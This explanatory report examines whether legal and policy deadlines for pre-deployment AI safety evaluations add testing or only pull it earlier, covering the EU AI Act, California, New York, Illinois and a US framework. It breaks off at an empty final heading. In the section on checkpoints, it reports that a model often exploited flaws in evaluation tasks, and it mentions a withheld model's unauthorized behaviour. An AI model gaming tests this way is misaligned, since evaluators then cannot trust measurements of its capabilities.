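# Do deadlines for AI safety evaluations add testing or only move it earlier?

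## What is the difference between adding safety tests and moving them earlier?

A pre-deployment evaluation tests an AI model's dangerous capabilities, behaviour or safeguards before its release. Laws and company policies now set dates for these tests. If the number of tests rises as a date approaches, developers may be running tests they would otherwise have skipped, or they may be running planned tests sooner. The count on the day of the deadline looks the same either way, but extra tests add to what the world eventually knows about AI risks, while moving planned tests earlier only provides the same knowledge sooner.

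### One test and two kinds of deadline

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a test that the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, ran in spring 2026 on a model from the American company Anthropic. Researchers built a simulated corporate network and divided a complete takeover of it into 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance. They estimated that a person would need about 20 hours for the whole attack. They then gave the model access to the network and told it to attack, ten times in all. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the network, succeeding in three of the ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended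 system. This report counts the whole exercise as one test.

A deadline for a test like this can depend on the calendar or on a model's release. A calendar deadline is a fixed date from which a duty applies, or by which a developer must meet it. A release-triggered deadline requires the developer to act before or at each model's release, whenever that is. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes both kinds. Microsoft and the South Korean company Naver use calendar deadlines. Microsoft commits to a first-stage assessment of its most advanced models at least every six months, and Naver aims for one every three months. Release-triggered deadlines appear in California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments before or at the deployment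 of a new model, and in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market.

A law with release-triggered duties still has a calendar deadline, which is the day the law starts to apply. Developers can't move a date set in a statute, but they choose their own release dates and therefore when release-triggered deadlines fall.

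### Counting the difference

Economists use the term "intertemporal substitution" for doing something at a different time because the incentives have changed. In *Vaccinating Now or Vaccinating Later*, a study of a vaccination deadline for school-leavers in Western Australia, Martinenghi, Genie and colleagues (2025) distinguish a "pull-forward" effect from a "net" effect. Applied to AI testing, the pull-forward effect is the part of a rise in tests before a deadline that would have happened later anyway, and the net effect is the tests that would never have happened without the deadline.

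Both definitions depend on a counterfactual: what the same developers would have done had there been no deadline. Let N₁(t) be the number of tests that developers have completed by time t with the deadline in place, counting from the day they learn of it. Let N₀(t) be the number they would have completed by the same time without it. The effect of the deadline at time t is then

D(t) = N₁(t) − N₀(t)

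If a deadline only moves tests earlier, D rises as the deadline approaches because developers run planned tests ahead of schedule. After the deadline, they have fewer planned tests left to run, so N₀ catches up with N₁ and D returns to zero. If the deadline only adds tests, D stays above zero permanently. If it does both, D rises and then falls to a level above zero.

Suppose a developer learns of a deadline six months ahead. Without the deadline, it would run 20 tests by that date and a total of 40 by six months after it. With the deadline, it runs 34 tests by that date and a total of 44 by six months after it.

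| Cumulative tests | At the deadline | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Without the deadline, N₀ | 20 | 40 |
| With the deadline, N₁ | 34 | 44 |
| Difference, D | 14 | 4 |

By the day of the deadline, the developer has run 14 more tests than it would have without the rule, but half a year later it is only 4 ahead. The rule therefore added 4 tests and moved 10 earlier that the developer would have run in the following six months. An official who stopped counting at the deadline would credit the rule with more than three times its lasting effect.

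This split assumes that the developer ran all four of the lasting tests by the deadline, which the totals alone do not establish. The developer might instead have moved all 14 extra tests forward from the next half-year, then run four new, unplanned tests after the deadline. In either case, it runs 10 tests in the second half-year (20 planned minus 10 already done in the first case, and 20 minus 14 plus 4 in the second). Without the assumption, we can conclude only that the developer moved between 10 and 14 of the extra tests.

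Six months must also be long enough for the effect to settle. If the developer had run some tests early that were planned for the year after, D would keep falling after the last count, and some of the four "lasting" tests would really be early ones. Martinenghi and colleagues likewise say that vaccination researchers have to follow people who faced the deadline and people who did not until the gap between the two groups stops changing, which can take months.

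### What an earlier test is worth

The ten moved tests may still have done some good. Earlier vaccination brings earlier immunity, which matters a great deal when a disease is spreading fast. For an AI model, it usually matters most whether a test happens before release, because the developer can then change what it releases instead of discovering a danger when users already have the model.

In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after its researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which cites a Wall Street Journal report. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behaviour. OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays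 latest model over security concerns*, 2026). If OpenAI had run the same tests in November, it might have found the same faults, but only after releasing the model. Tests can also lead a company to release a model with extra protection. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies that added safeguards to new models in 2025 because pre-deployment tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

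Moving a test from after a model's release to before it therefore adds protection even if the total number of tests never changes. Suppose that six of the ten moved tests would otherwise have come after a release, and that the other four moved from two weeks before a release to six weeks before. The first six give the developer's customers protection they would not have had, while the other four give the developer some extra time to fix whatever the tests reveal. D(t) counts all ten the same way, so measuring a deadline's effect on safety requires the release dates as well as the test dates.

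Some dangers arise before a model is released, so testing only at release is too late for them. OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and GPT-6 Astra and similar models must pass it before the company uses them internally. METR points out that merely possessing a model with hazardous capabilities is risky if the developer's security cannot prevent theft.

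However, a model keeps changing during development, and a test covers only the version that the testers had. AISI first tested Mythos Preview on an early checkpoint, a version saved during development. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes that checkpoint from the much stronger version that Anthropic gave to partner organisations on 7 April. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports later tests of a newer checkpoint, which completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, up from three. In three of ten attempts, it also took over a second simulated network that the earlier checkpoint had been unable to complete. Anyone who relied only on the first round would have underestimated the model that the partners received.

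Outside evaluators sometimes get the final version of a model, but testing that version removes only one source of error. METR (2026) had access to the final checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and still could not produce a firm measurement, because the model so often exploited flaws in the test tasks. METR estimated that the model could complete tasks of about 11 hours half the time if cheating counted as failure, and tasks of more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

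The best time to test a model is probably when it has nearly stopped changing but the developer can still act on the result. A deadline helps if it moves a test from after release towards that point. If it moves the test much earlier than that, the result may apply to a version of the model that nobody will use.

### Other ways to respond to a deadline

A developer can also release a model earlier instead of changing its tests. If a rule covers only models released after a certain date, a model released before then is either exempt altogether or falls under a legacy clause, which exempts products already on the market or gives them more time. The developer may even test less in the rush, which would make D negative.

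The developer can instead delay the release. Under a release-triggered deadline, this lets it run every test on the original schedule and still finish before users get the model. Protection improves even though D stays at zero throughout, so a study of only the number and dates of tests would miss the benefit. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, though because of its own test results rather than a legal deadline.

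A developer could also run shorter tests. Replacing ten long tests with twenty short ones would double the number of tests, but the developer might learn less from them. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, which had spent six months testing GPT-4, was giving testers only days with its newer model o3. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relays the report, and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The newspaper's sources attributed the hurry to competition with other companies, so the episode isn't evidence about legal deadlines. It does show how much a developer can shorten testing and still report that it tested the model.

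A developer can also publish tests that it has already run. This doesn't change N₁, but outsiders who see only published tests will see a rise and may mistake it for a net effect. OpenAI did something similar with its procedures in May 2026, when it published a governance framework explaining how its safety practices align with the Californian and European rules. Its existing Preparedness Framework remained its basis for managing the most serious risks. Publishing earlier tests is useful because other people can then check the work, but those tests should not be counted as new.

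### How a comparison group stands in for the counterfactual

Nobody can observe N₀, so researchers have to estimate it, usually by looking at a similar group that faced no deadline. N₀ is certainly not zero, because companies also submit to tests voluntarily. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 model assessments by May 2026, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

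The method is difference-in-differences, which *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) calls arguably the most popular research design for settings without a true experiment. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. To find out how expanding Medicaid changed insurance coverage, a researcher takes the change in coverage in the states that expanded it and subtracts the change in the states that did not.

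Suppose the developer in the example above ran 12 tests in the six months before it learned of the deadline and 34 in the six months before the deadline itself. Over the same period, a similar developer outside the rule went from 10 tests to 18, a rise of 8. If the first developer had followed the same trend, it would have run 12 + 8 = 20 tests before the deadline. The estimated effect is therefore 34 − 20 = 14 tests, which is the value of D at the deadline. A real study would compare many developers under the rule with many outside it.

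The calculation works only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the deadline. Similar trends beforehand make that more plausible but cannot prove it. *COVID-19 Policy Impact Evaluation* (2020), a guide to common design problems, also stresses this limit. The method further assumes that the rule had no effect before the researcher's "after" period began. Deadlines make that assumption hard to meet, because developers know the date in advance and pull-forward is a reaction to knowing it. If a researcher compared the six months before the deadline with the six months after it, the developer's tests would appear to drop from 34 to 10. With the comparison developer steady at 18, the estimate would be a loss of 24 tests, even though the deadline actually added four. The baseline has to end before developers learn of the deadline, and the researcher has to repeat the estimate at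 later dates, as Martinenghi and colleagues did day by day, to see where D levels off.

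## Which AI rules set deadlines, and what do they require?

To choose a baseline, a researcher has to know when developers learned of each rule, when it took effect and what it required. The main rules on testing advanced AI models come from the European Union, three American states and the US federal government. Only the EU's AI Act expressly requires developers to test. The state laws are California's *SB 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). They require large developers to write and follow safety plans, and to publish summaries of the risk assessments they make. The federal government has a voluntary framework for examining models before release, but it has not published the terms.

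To decide which models count as advanced, the EU and the states both use training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations performed to train a model.

| Rule | Who is covered | Date or trigger | What the developer must do | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026; older models have until 2 August 2027 | Test models, assess and reduce risks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
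| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Providers of those models that sign it | Before each release, with later updates | Complete a full risk assessment and report it to the EU's AI Office | None of its own; the Act's fines apply |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2026, then each release | Follow its own plan, publish summaries of risk assessments | $1 million per violation |
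| New York, RAISE Act | Same thresholds | 1 January 2027, then each release | Much the same, plus registration | $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same thresholds | 1 January 2027, then each release; plans and audits from 1 January 2028 | Much the same, plus registration and a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| US voluntary framework | Unpublished | Up to 30 days before release | Give the government access to the model | Unpublished |

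### Testing under the AI Act

The AI Act became law in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, began a year later. Most providers of these models must keep technical documentation that includes the results of their evaluations. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly those whose capabilities match or exceed the most advanced models available. These providers must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

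The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Since developers plan their training runs in advance, that notice can be due long before the model is finished.

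Article 55 does not set a number of days between a test and a release. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is more specific. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies with the Act in some other way. The Code's safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk. Before releasing one, a signatory identifies the risks, runs evaluations, estimates how likely and how severe the harms are, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must assess four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It also runs lighter tests at points in development that it has chosen beforehand, and normally brings in independent evaluators. The Code suggests 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations.

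By the time of release, the signatory sends a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The signatory can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it is acting in good faith and supplies an interim version first. It updates the reports on its most capable models at least every six months while they stay on the market.

For the first year, the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these duties. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines. A company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million.

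### Following a plan the developer wrote

California's SB 53 leaves the choice of tests to the developer and does not set a pass mark or specify how long testing should take. A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes committed without human oversight, or a model escaping control. The plan must cover how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it uses the results when deciding on a release, and how it uses outside evaluators.

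The plan is binding once published. If a developer promises to test whether every frontier model can help with biological weapons and then skips the test, it can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million, though only the state's attorney general can sue for it. If the developer promises only to consider such a test, the attorney general has much less to enforce. The law therefore gives developers a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to promise less. Companies made similar commitments at the Seoul AI summit in 2024, but those carried no legal penalty.

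A developer may also change its plan if it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Read literally, the law would let a developer drop a test on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and explain the change three weeks later. The developer would still have to publish a truthful report by Tuesday, because the law requires one no later than the release of each new frontier model.

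For a large developer, that report must summarise the risk assessments made under the plan, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and the other steps taken to follow the plan. The developer can include this information in a system card, the report on capabilities, tests and safeguards that many companies already publish with a new model. The report's deadline also affects the tests, since a developer can't summarise results it doesn't have. A developer that used no outside evaluators would still satisfy the disclosure rule by saying so.

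The wording also gives developers some control over when the duty arises. The law treats a model as deployed when the developer makes it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving a model to a government institute for testing doesn't count as deployment, but a limited release to business partners probably does. An update needs a new report if it is a "substantially modified version" of an existing model, and the developer must explain in its own plan how it decides whether an update meets that definition.

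Use inside the company never counts as deployment, but a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies, so this is an adjustable calendar deadline. They are confidential, so a researcher counting published tests would not see them.

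New York's law closely resembles California's, but its wording is slightly stronger. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject in its plan, while California's law requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. New York also lets a new office in its Department of Financial Services write further rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. That office could in principle make the testing duties more specific without another vote in the legislature.

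A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement, under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). The developer must renew the statement every two years, and failure to file costs $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026). Breaking the main duties carries a larger penalty, capped at $1 million per violation according to Morrison Foerster's law firm alert *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. When the governor signed the first version of the act in December 2025, her office had announced $3 million for repeat violations. Registration has opened, and Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce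 RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois adds an audit, which starts on 1 January 2028, a year after its law takes effect. Large developers must file a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027, but their duty to have a safety plan begins with the audits in 2028, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also notes. The Senate's text of the bill gives no separate starting date for the rule on release reports, so that rule appears to apply from 2027. If so, for a year Illinois will require summaries of assessments made under a plan that it does not yet require. In practice, large developers will already have plans because of the laws in California and New York.

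Under the Illinois Senate's text, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with its duties on plans and reports. The auditor gets access to the unredacted documents, examines the company's internal controls and records any material departures. An audit could reveal that a developer skipped a promised test, but the auditor doesn't have to run the test itself. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the audits as safety audits of frontier models, which could give the impression that the auditor tests the models. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

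### The federal framework

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. Officials finalised the framework in August, but in November The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that the administration would not disclose details. Outsiders therefore can't tell which models the framework covers, what the government tests, or whether a developer has to wait for the results.

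A developer may not feel free to refuse. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) points out that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis concludes that the government has created a licensing system in practice. If so, the real penalty for not cooperating is a delayed or cancelled release, which could cost a developer far more than a $1 million fine. But that is an inference from two episodes, and the unpublished terms might be milder.

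### Dates to hurry towards

The starting dates of these rules give developers different reasons to act early, and only some of those reasons concern testing.

The EU's first date, 2 August 2025, mainly gave developers a reason to release early. Under the Act's legacy clause, a model on the market before that day has until 2 August 2027 to comply, while a model released that day had to comply at once. A developer with a model nearly ready in July 2025 could gain two years by releasing it slightly sooner.

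The end of the legacy period, by contrast, does set a deadline for testing. By 2 August 2027, a provider must have evaluated any old model in the systemic-risk group or withdrawn it from the EU market. AI companies replace their models quickly, and many models from before August 2025 will have few users by then. The clause may therefore lead to fewer late tests than there are exempted models.

On 2 August 2026, the consequences of ignoring existing testing duties changed, but no new testing duty began. Providers of newer models had already been under the same duties for a year. A developer that had put off its evaluations had a reason to finish them by that date. The resulting tests could be ones it would otherwise have run later, ones it would never have run, or a mix of both. The date gave developers that had complied all along no reason to hurry.

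SB 53 has no explicit clause for older models, but it requires release reports only for models deployed after it took effect. A developer that released a model on 31 December 2025 avoided the report for that model, unless it later modified the model substantially. Releasing early helped less than it would have in Europe, because the developer's safety plan has to cover all its frontier models, including old ones. The plan was due on 1 January 2026, so developers had a reason to finish writing it by then, whether or not they ran more tests.

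The effects of the New York and Illinois laws will probably be harder to detect in the data. Davis Wright Tremaine, another law firm, calls the three state laws "substantially harmonized" and regards them as a de facto national standard. A developer that already complies with California's SB 53 will have little new testing to do by 1 January 2027. New York's law should therefore be compared with a world in which California's law already applies. Comparing it with a world without any such laws would attribute California's effect to New York. The Illinois audits could change behaviour more, because a company that expects an auditor in 2028 has a reason to check in 2027 whether it has run the tests it promised.

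The rules also differ in how much notice they gave. California gave developers the least, with Governor Gavin Newsom signing SB 53 on 29 September 2025, about three months before it took effect. Developers had some earlier warning, though. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the law as the successor to a stricter bill, SB 1047, that Newsom vetoed in 2024. New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, nine months before its effective date. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, six months before its first duties and almost 18 months before the audits. The EU gave a year's notice of its duties for general-purpose models and two years' notice of the fines.

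After these starting dates, most of the rules set conditions that a developer must meet each time it releases a model. A developer that releases five new frontier models in a year has to publish five reports under SB 53, and testing one model early doesn't remove the duty for the next. A lasting effect of the rules would appear as more testing per model, or as more of the testing finished before release, and wouldn't necessarily cause a peak on any single day. Other duties, such as quarterly summaries, six-monthly updates and yearly audits, recur on a schedule whether or not the developer releases anything.

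### Which models the rules reach

All three states define a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, raised doubts about how many models this definition covers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

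Whether SB 53 covers those models depends on which operations the figure includes. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then improve it with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model gets rewards for good answers. Under SB 53, the operations from all these stages count toward the threshold. Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10²⁵ operations on pretraining and 4 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning. Neither stage reaches the threshold alone, but the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the result is a frontier model. If Anthropic's figure had covered only pretraining, it would not have shown whether the law applies to those models.

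The figure apparently includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification on social media relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. If so, most of Anthropic's 2026 releases fell below the threshold and did not require a release report under SB 53.

There are two reasons for caution. First, SB 53 also counts the computing power used to train any earlier model that a new one builds on. If a developer takes a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and trains it for another 3 × 10²⁵, the new version crosses the threshold, even though the extra training was modest. The clarification, as backslashN reports it, doesn't address this case. Second, a developer can use distillation, which means training a smaller model on the output of a larger one. SB 53 doesn't mention the computing power spent on training the larger model or generating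 its output. The explanatory recitals of the EU's Act do count the generation of synthetic training data, so the same model could have a higher total under the EU's Act than under SB 53.

"Most" also leaves room for exceptions, which are likely to be the most important models. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov argues that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, having used more than 10²⁶ operations. He guesses that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 used fewer. These are an outsider's estimates and are uncertain, since he had earlier put the initial training of the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times the legal threshold.

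A developer becomes a frontier developer by training a single model above the threshold. If Anthropic has trained one, it must have a safety plan, report critical incidents involving its frontier models and protect employees who raise concerns. It still doesn't need a release report for its smaller models. If its plan promises tests for those models too, it might be penalized for skipping them, but the law requires the plan to cover only frontier models, so a court would have to decide whether the voluntary promise is enforceable.

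The EU's compute threshold is one-tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. A Claude model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall outside the state laws' definition, but the EU would presume that it poses systemic risk. For many recent models, the AI Act may therefore be the only one of these laws that requires tests or a report on them at release. The Commission can also designate a model below the EU threshold as posing systemic risk.

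The revenue threshold further narrows the state laws. A frontier developer with annual revenue of $500 million or less must publish only basic facts with each frontier model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It needn't publish a safety plan or summarise any risk assessments. SB 53's civil penalties also apply only to large developers, so a smaller one wouldn't face the $1 million fine even if it failed to publish the basic facts. The law counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a large company can't avoid the rules by placing its AI work in a small subsidiary. Because the law uses the previous calendar year's revenue, a company that passes $500 million during 2027 becomes a large developer on 1 January 2028, a deadline it can anticipate.

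By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definitions so that they still cover models at the frontier. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that a model will qualify, and whether outsiders can verify this. Developers can predict how much compute a model will use because they budget for it, but Nesov's overestimate suggests that outsiders have trouble verifying the amount.

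Kaplan's post discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before its later training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on this measure and not cross them until they reach a set milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. Going further would then depend on progress in oversight, rather than on a date or a release. Kaplan supports work on shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as the limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which SB 53 counts.

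## What safety testing did developers do before the law required it?

Developers were testing their most capable models for years before any of these laws applied, so only testing beyond what they already did counts as an effect of the laws. The amount of testing varied greatly. By early 2025 OpenAI was publishing detailed safety results for its leading models, while the Chinese company DeepSeek had released its V3 model without any.

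### Testing by choice

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. Between those dates, it asked more than 50 outside experts to try to get harmful output from early versions, a practice called red-teaming. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether those versions could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help. They could not, but the center did not have access to the final version. OpenAI published a system card describing this work when it released the model.

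Governments then began asking for promises. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, told the White House that they would have both staff and outsiders red-team their new models. Nine more companies joined over the following year. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, eight companies agreed to "deepen" access to their models before release, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. But by late April 2024, three of four major developers had not yet given Britain's AISI the access they had agreed to, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

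*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) reviewed what developers had published by early 2025. OpenAI's system card for o1 compared the model with and without its safeguards on tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic tested a version of Claude that seldom refused requests, and reported whether it crossed set thresholds. Google reported dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 1.5 only with the safeguards on. Meta reported its weapons tests of Llama 3.1 in a single sentence, saying it had not detected meaningful help to malicious actors. Alibaba published a brief check of how often its Qwen-2 model complied with requests about crime, fraud and similar subjects.

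Outside organizations did some of the testing that developers had not. METR had tested three OpenAI models and one Anthropic model for their ability to work autonomously. AISI had tested four leading models but published the results without naming them, so readers can't match those tests to release dates.

The most thorough developers went further in 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card of about 120 pages on 22 May, ten weeks before the EU's testing duties took effect and before California's governor signed SB 53.

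### Why they tested

Some developers had voluntarily committed to testing their models. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of what are now called frontier safety frameworks. In these documents, a company explains how it will test its models for severe risks and how it will respond to the results. By March 2025, twelve companies had published one, and METR found that nine of them stated when or how often they would run evaluations.

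Customers and reputation also influenced which tests developers ran. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, interviewed ten people who develop or evaluate models, half of them at companies, about tests for problems such as bias and toxic output. One company employee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." A university researcher said that companies focus on toxic output because they already count it as a corporate risk, while bias is less closely tied to reputation.

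*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, found a similar pattern among the 16 companies that had made the promises. It scored them on 30 yes-or-no indicators, counting only what each company had disclosed by the end of 2024. All 16 reported what their models could do, which helps to sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every risk named in the promise.

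The promises probably caused little of this testing. The seven companies that signed first scored 69% on average, and the eight that signed two months later scored 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the promises better. They recommend that companies report what they did after signing and whether it differs from what they would have done anyway. What a company would have done anyway is the counterfactual N₀, which the company can estimate better than any outsider, although it has a motive to make itself look good.

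Developers had a year's notice of the AI Act's duties, and they had seen SB 1047 pass California's legislature in August 2024 before its veto. Some of the "voluntary" testing of late 2024 and 2025 may therefore have been preparation for regulation they expected. If so, counting all of it as voluntary would set the baseline too high and understate the law's effect. A baseline from 2023 is also flawed, because there were far fewer advanced models to test then.

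### Late and missing reports

Even the companies that tested most did not always publish on time.

| Model | Released | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | Same day |
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | Same day |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, experimental version | 25 March 2025 | Mid-April 2025 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No system card; some results in May 2025 |
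| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | Same day |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | August 2025 |

Google said it considered the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental and planned to publish a model card once the model became generally available. It also said it had already done safety tests and red-teaming. Google published a short card about three weeks after the release, while the model was still in preview.

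OpenAI gave a different reason for GPT-4.1, saying that the model was not at the frontier and so would not get a separate system card. A month later, it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and published results from its standard safety tests on a new web page.

Both explanations depend on a definition that the company chose. Under SB 53, calling a public release "experimental," as Google did, would probably not postpone the report. But a model like GPT-4.1 could still fall below the law's compute threshold.

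The case of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is more serious. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) notes that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, even though it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results.

### What the date of a report reveals

A published result proves that the test took place by the date of the report. If the report comes out with the model, the tests in it happened before release. If it comes out three weeks later, the developer may have tested the model either before or after release. If there is no report, the developer may or may not have tested the model at all.

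Suppose two developers each release a model on 1 March and publish a safety report on 1 April. One finished testing in February and the other in the middle of March, but their public records are identical. Suppose a law then requires the report on the day of release, and both developers keep their release dates. The first only has to publish sooner, while the second also has to finish testing at least two weeks earlier, which gives its users protection they would not have had. A study that measured the law's effect by publication dates would find the same one-month improvement at both companies.

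The largest count of when developers publish comes from Reuel and colleagues, who collected 186 reports that developers issued with their models, along with 248 sources published after release, most of them by outsiders. They examined seven subjects:

- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- unequal performance for different groups
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
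- the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content

For each subject, an annotator gave the report 0 for no mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result, and 3 for a result with enough detail to understand the method. Two annotators independently scored a sample of 390 items and gave the same score to 85% of them.

Reuel and colleagues found that developers reported 1,302 instances of their own evaluations (87%) at release and 191 (13%) later. Developer results on the fairness of GPT-3.5, for example, came out a year and a half after the model. Reuel and colleagues observe that late reports tended to be more comprehensive, but less useful to people who had already chosen a model.

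The 87% probably overstates how much developers reported at release. The figure of 1,302 equals 186 reports multiplied by seven subjects, so it appears to count every score, including zeros. The paper's totals for missing subjects add up to 873, and removing those leaves 429 instances in which a developer reported anything. If all 191 later instances contain real results, about 69% of developers' reporting came at release and 31% came afterwards, rather than 87% and 13%.

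Either way, the numbers are weak evidence about tests for catastrophic risks. Reuel and colleagues left out reports by METR, AISI and the British evaluator Apollo Research because subjects such as biological weapons were outside the study's scope. A company that never discloses its environmental impact might still promptly publish its tests for weapons risks.

The finding that reporting sometimes declined is more useful for setting a baseline. Meta gave detailed results on bias for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, but mentioned bias only vaguely for its most recent release. Reporting of environmental impact fell sharply across the industry after the third quarter of 2023. One interviewee said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies preferred to report nothing. If testing for severe risks would also have declined without a law, a law that kept it level would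 have a real effect, even though the number of tests per model would stay the same.

The scores also vary widely from quarter to quarter. The average for reports issued with new models rose from 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.66 in the third, when the EU AI Act's duties began. That rise is weak evidence that the Act had an effect, because the third-quarter figure covers only 11 models and a different mix of companies releases models each quarter. The average had also been 0.69 in early 2024, well before the duties applied.

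### The Seoul deadline

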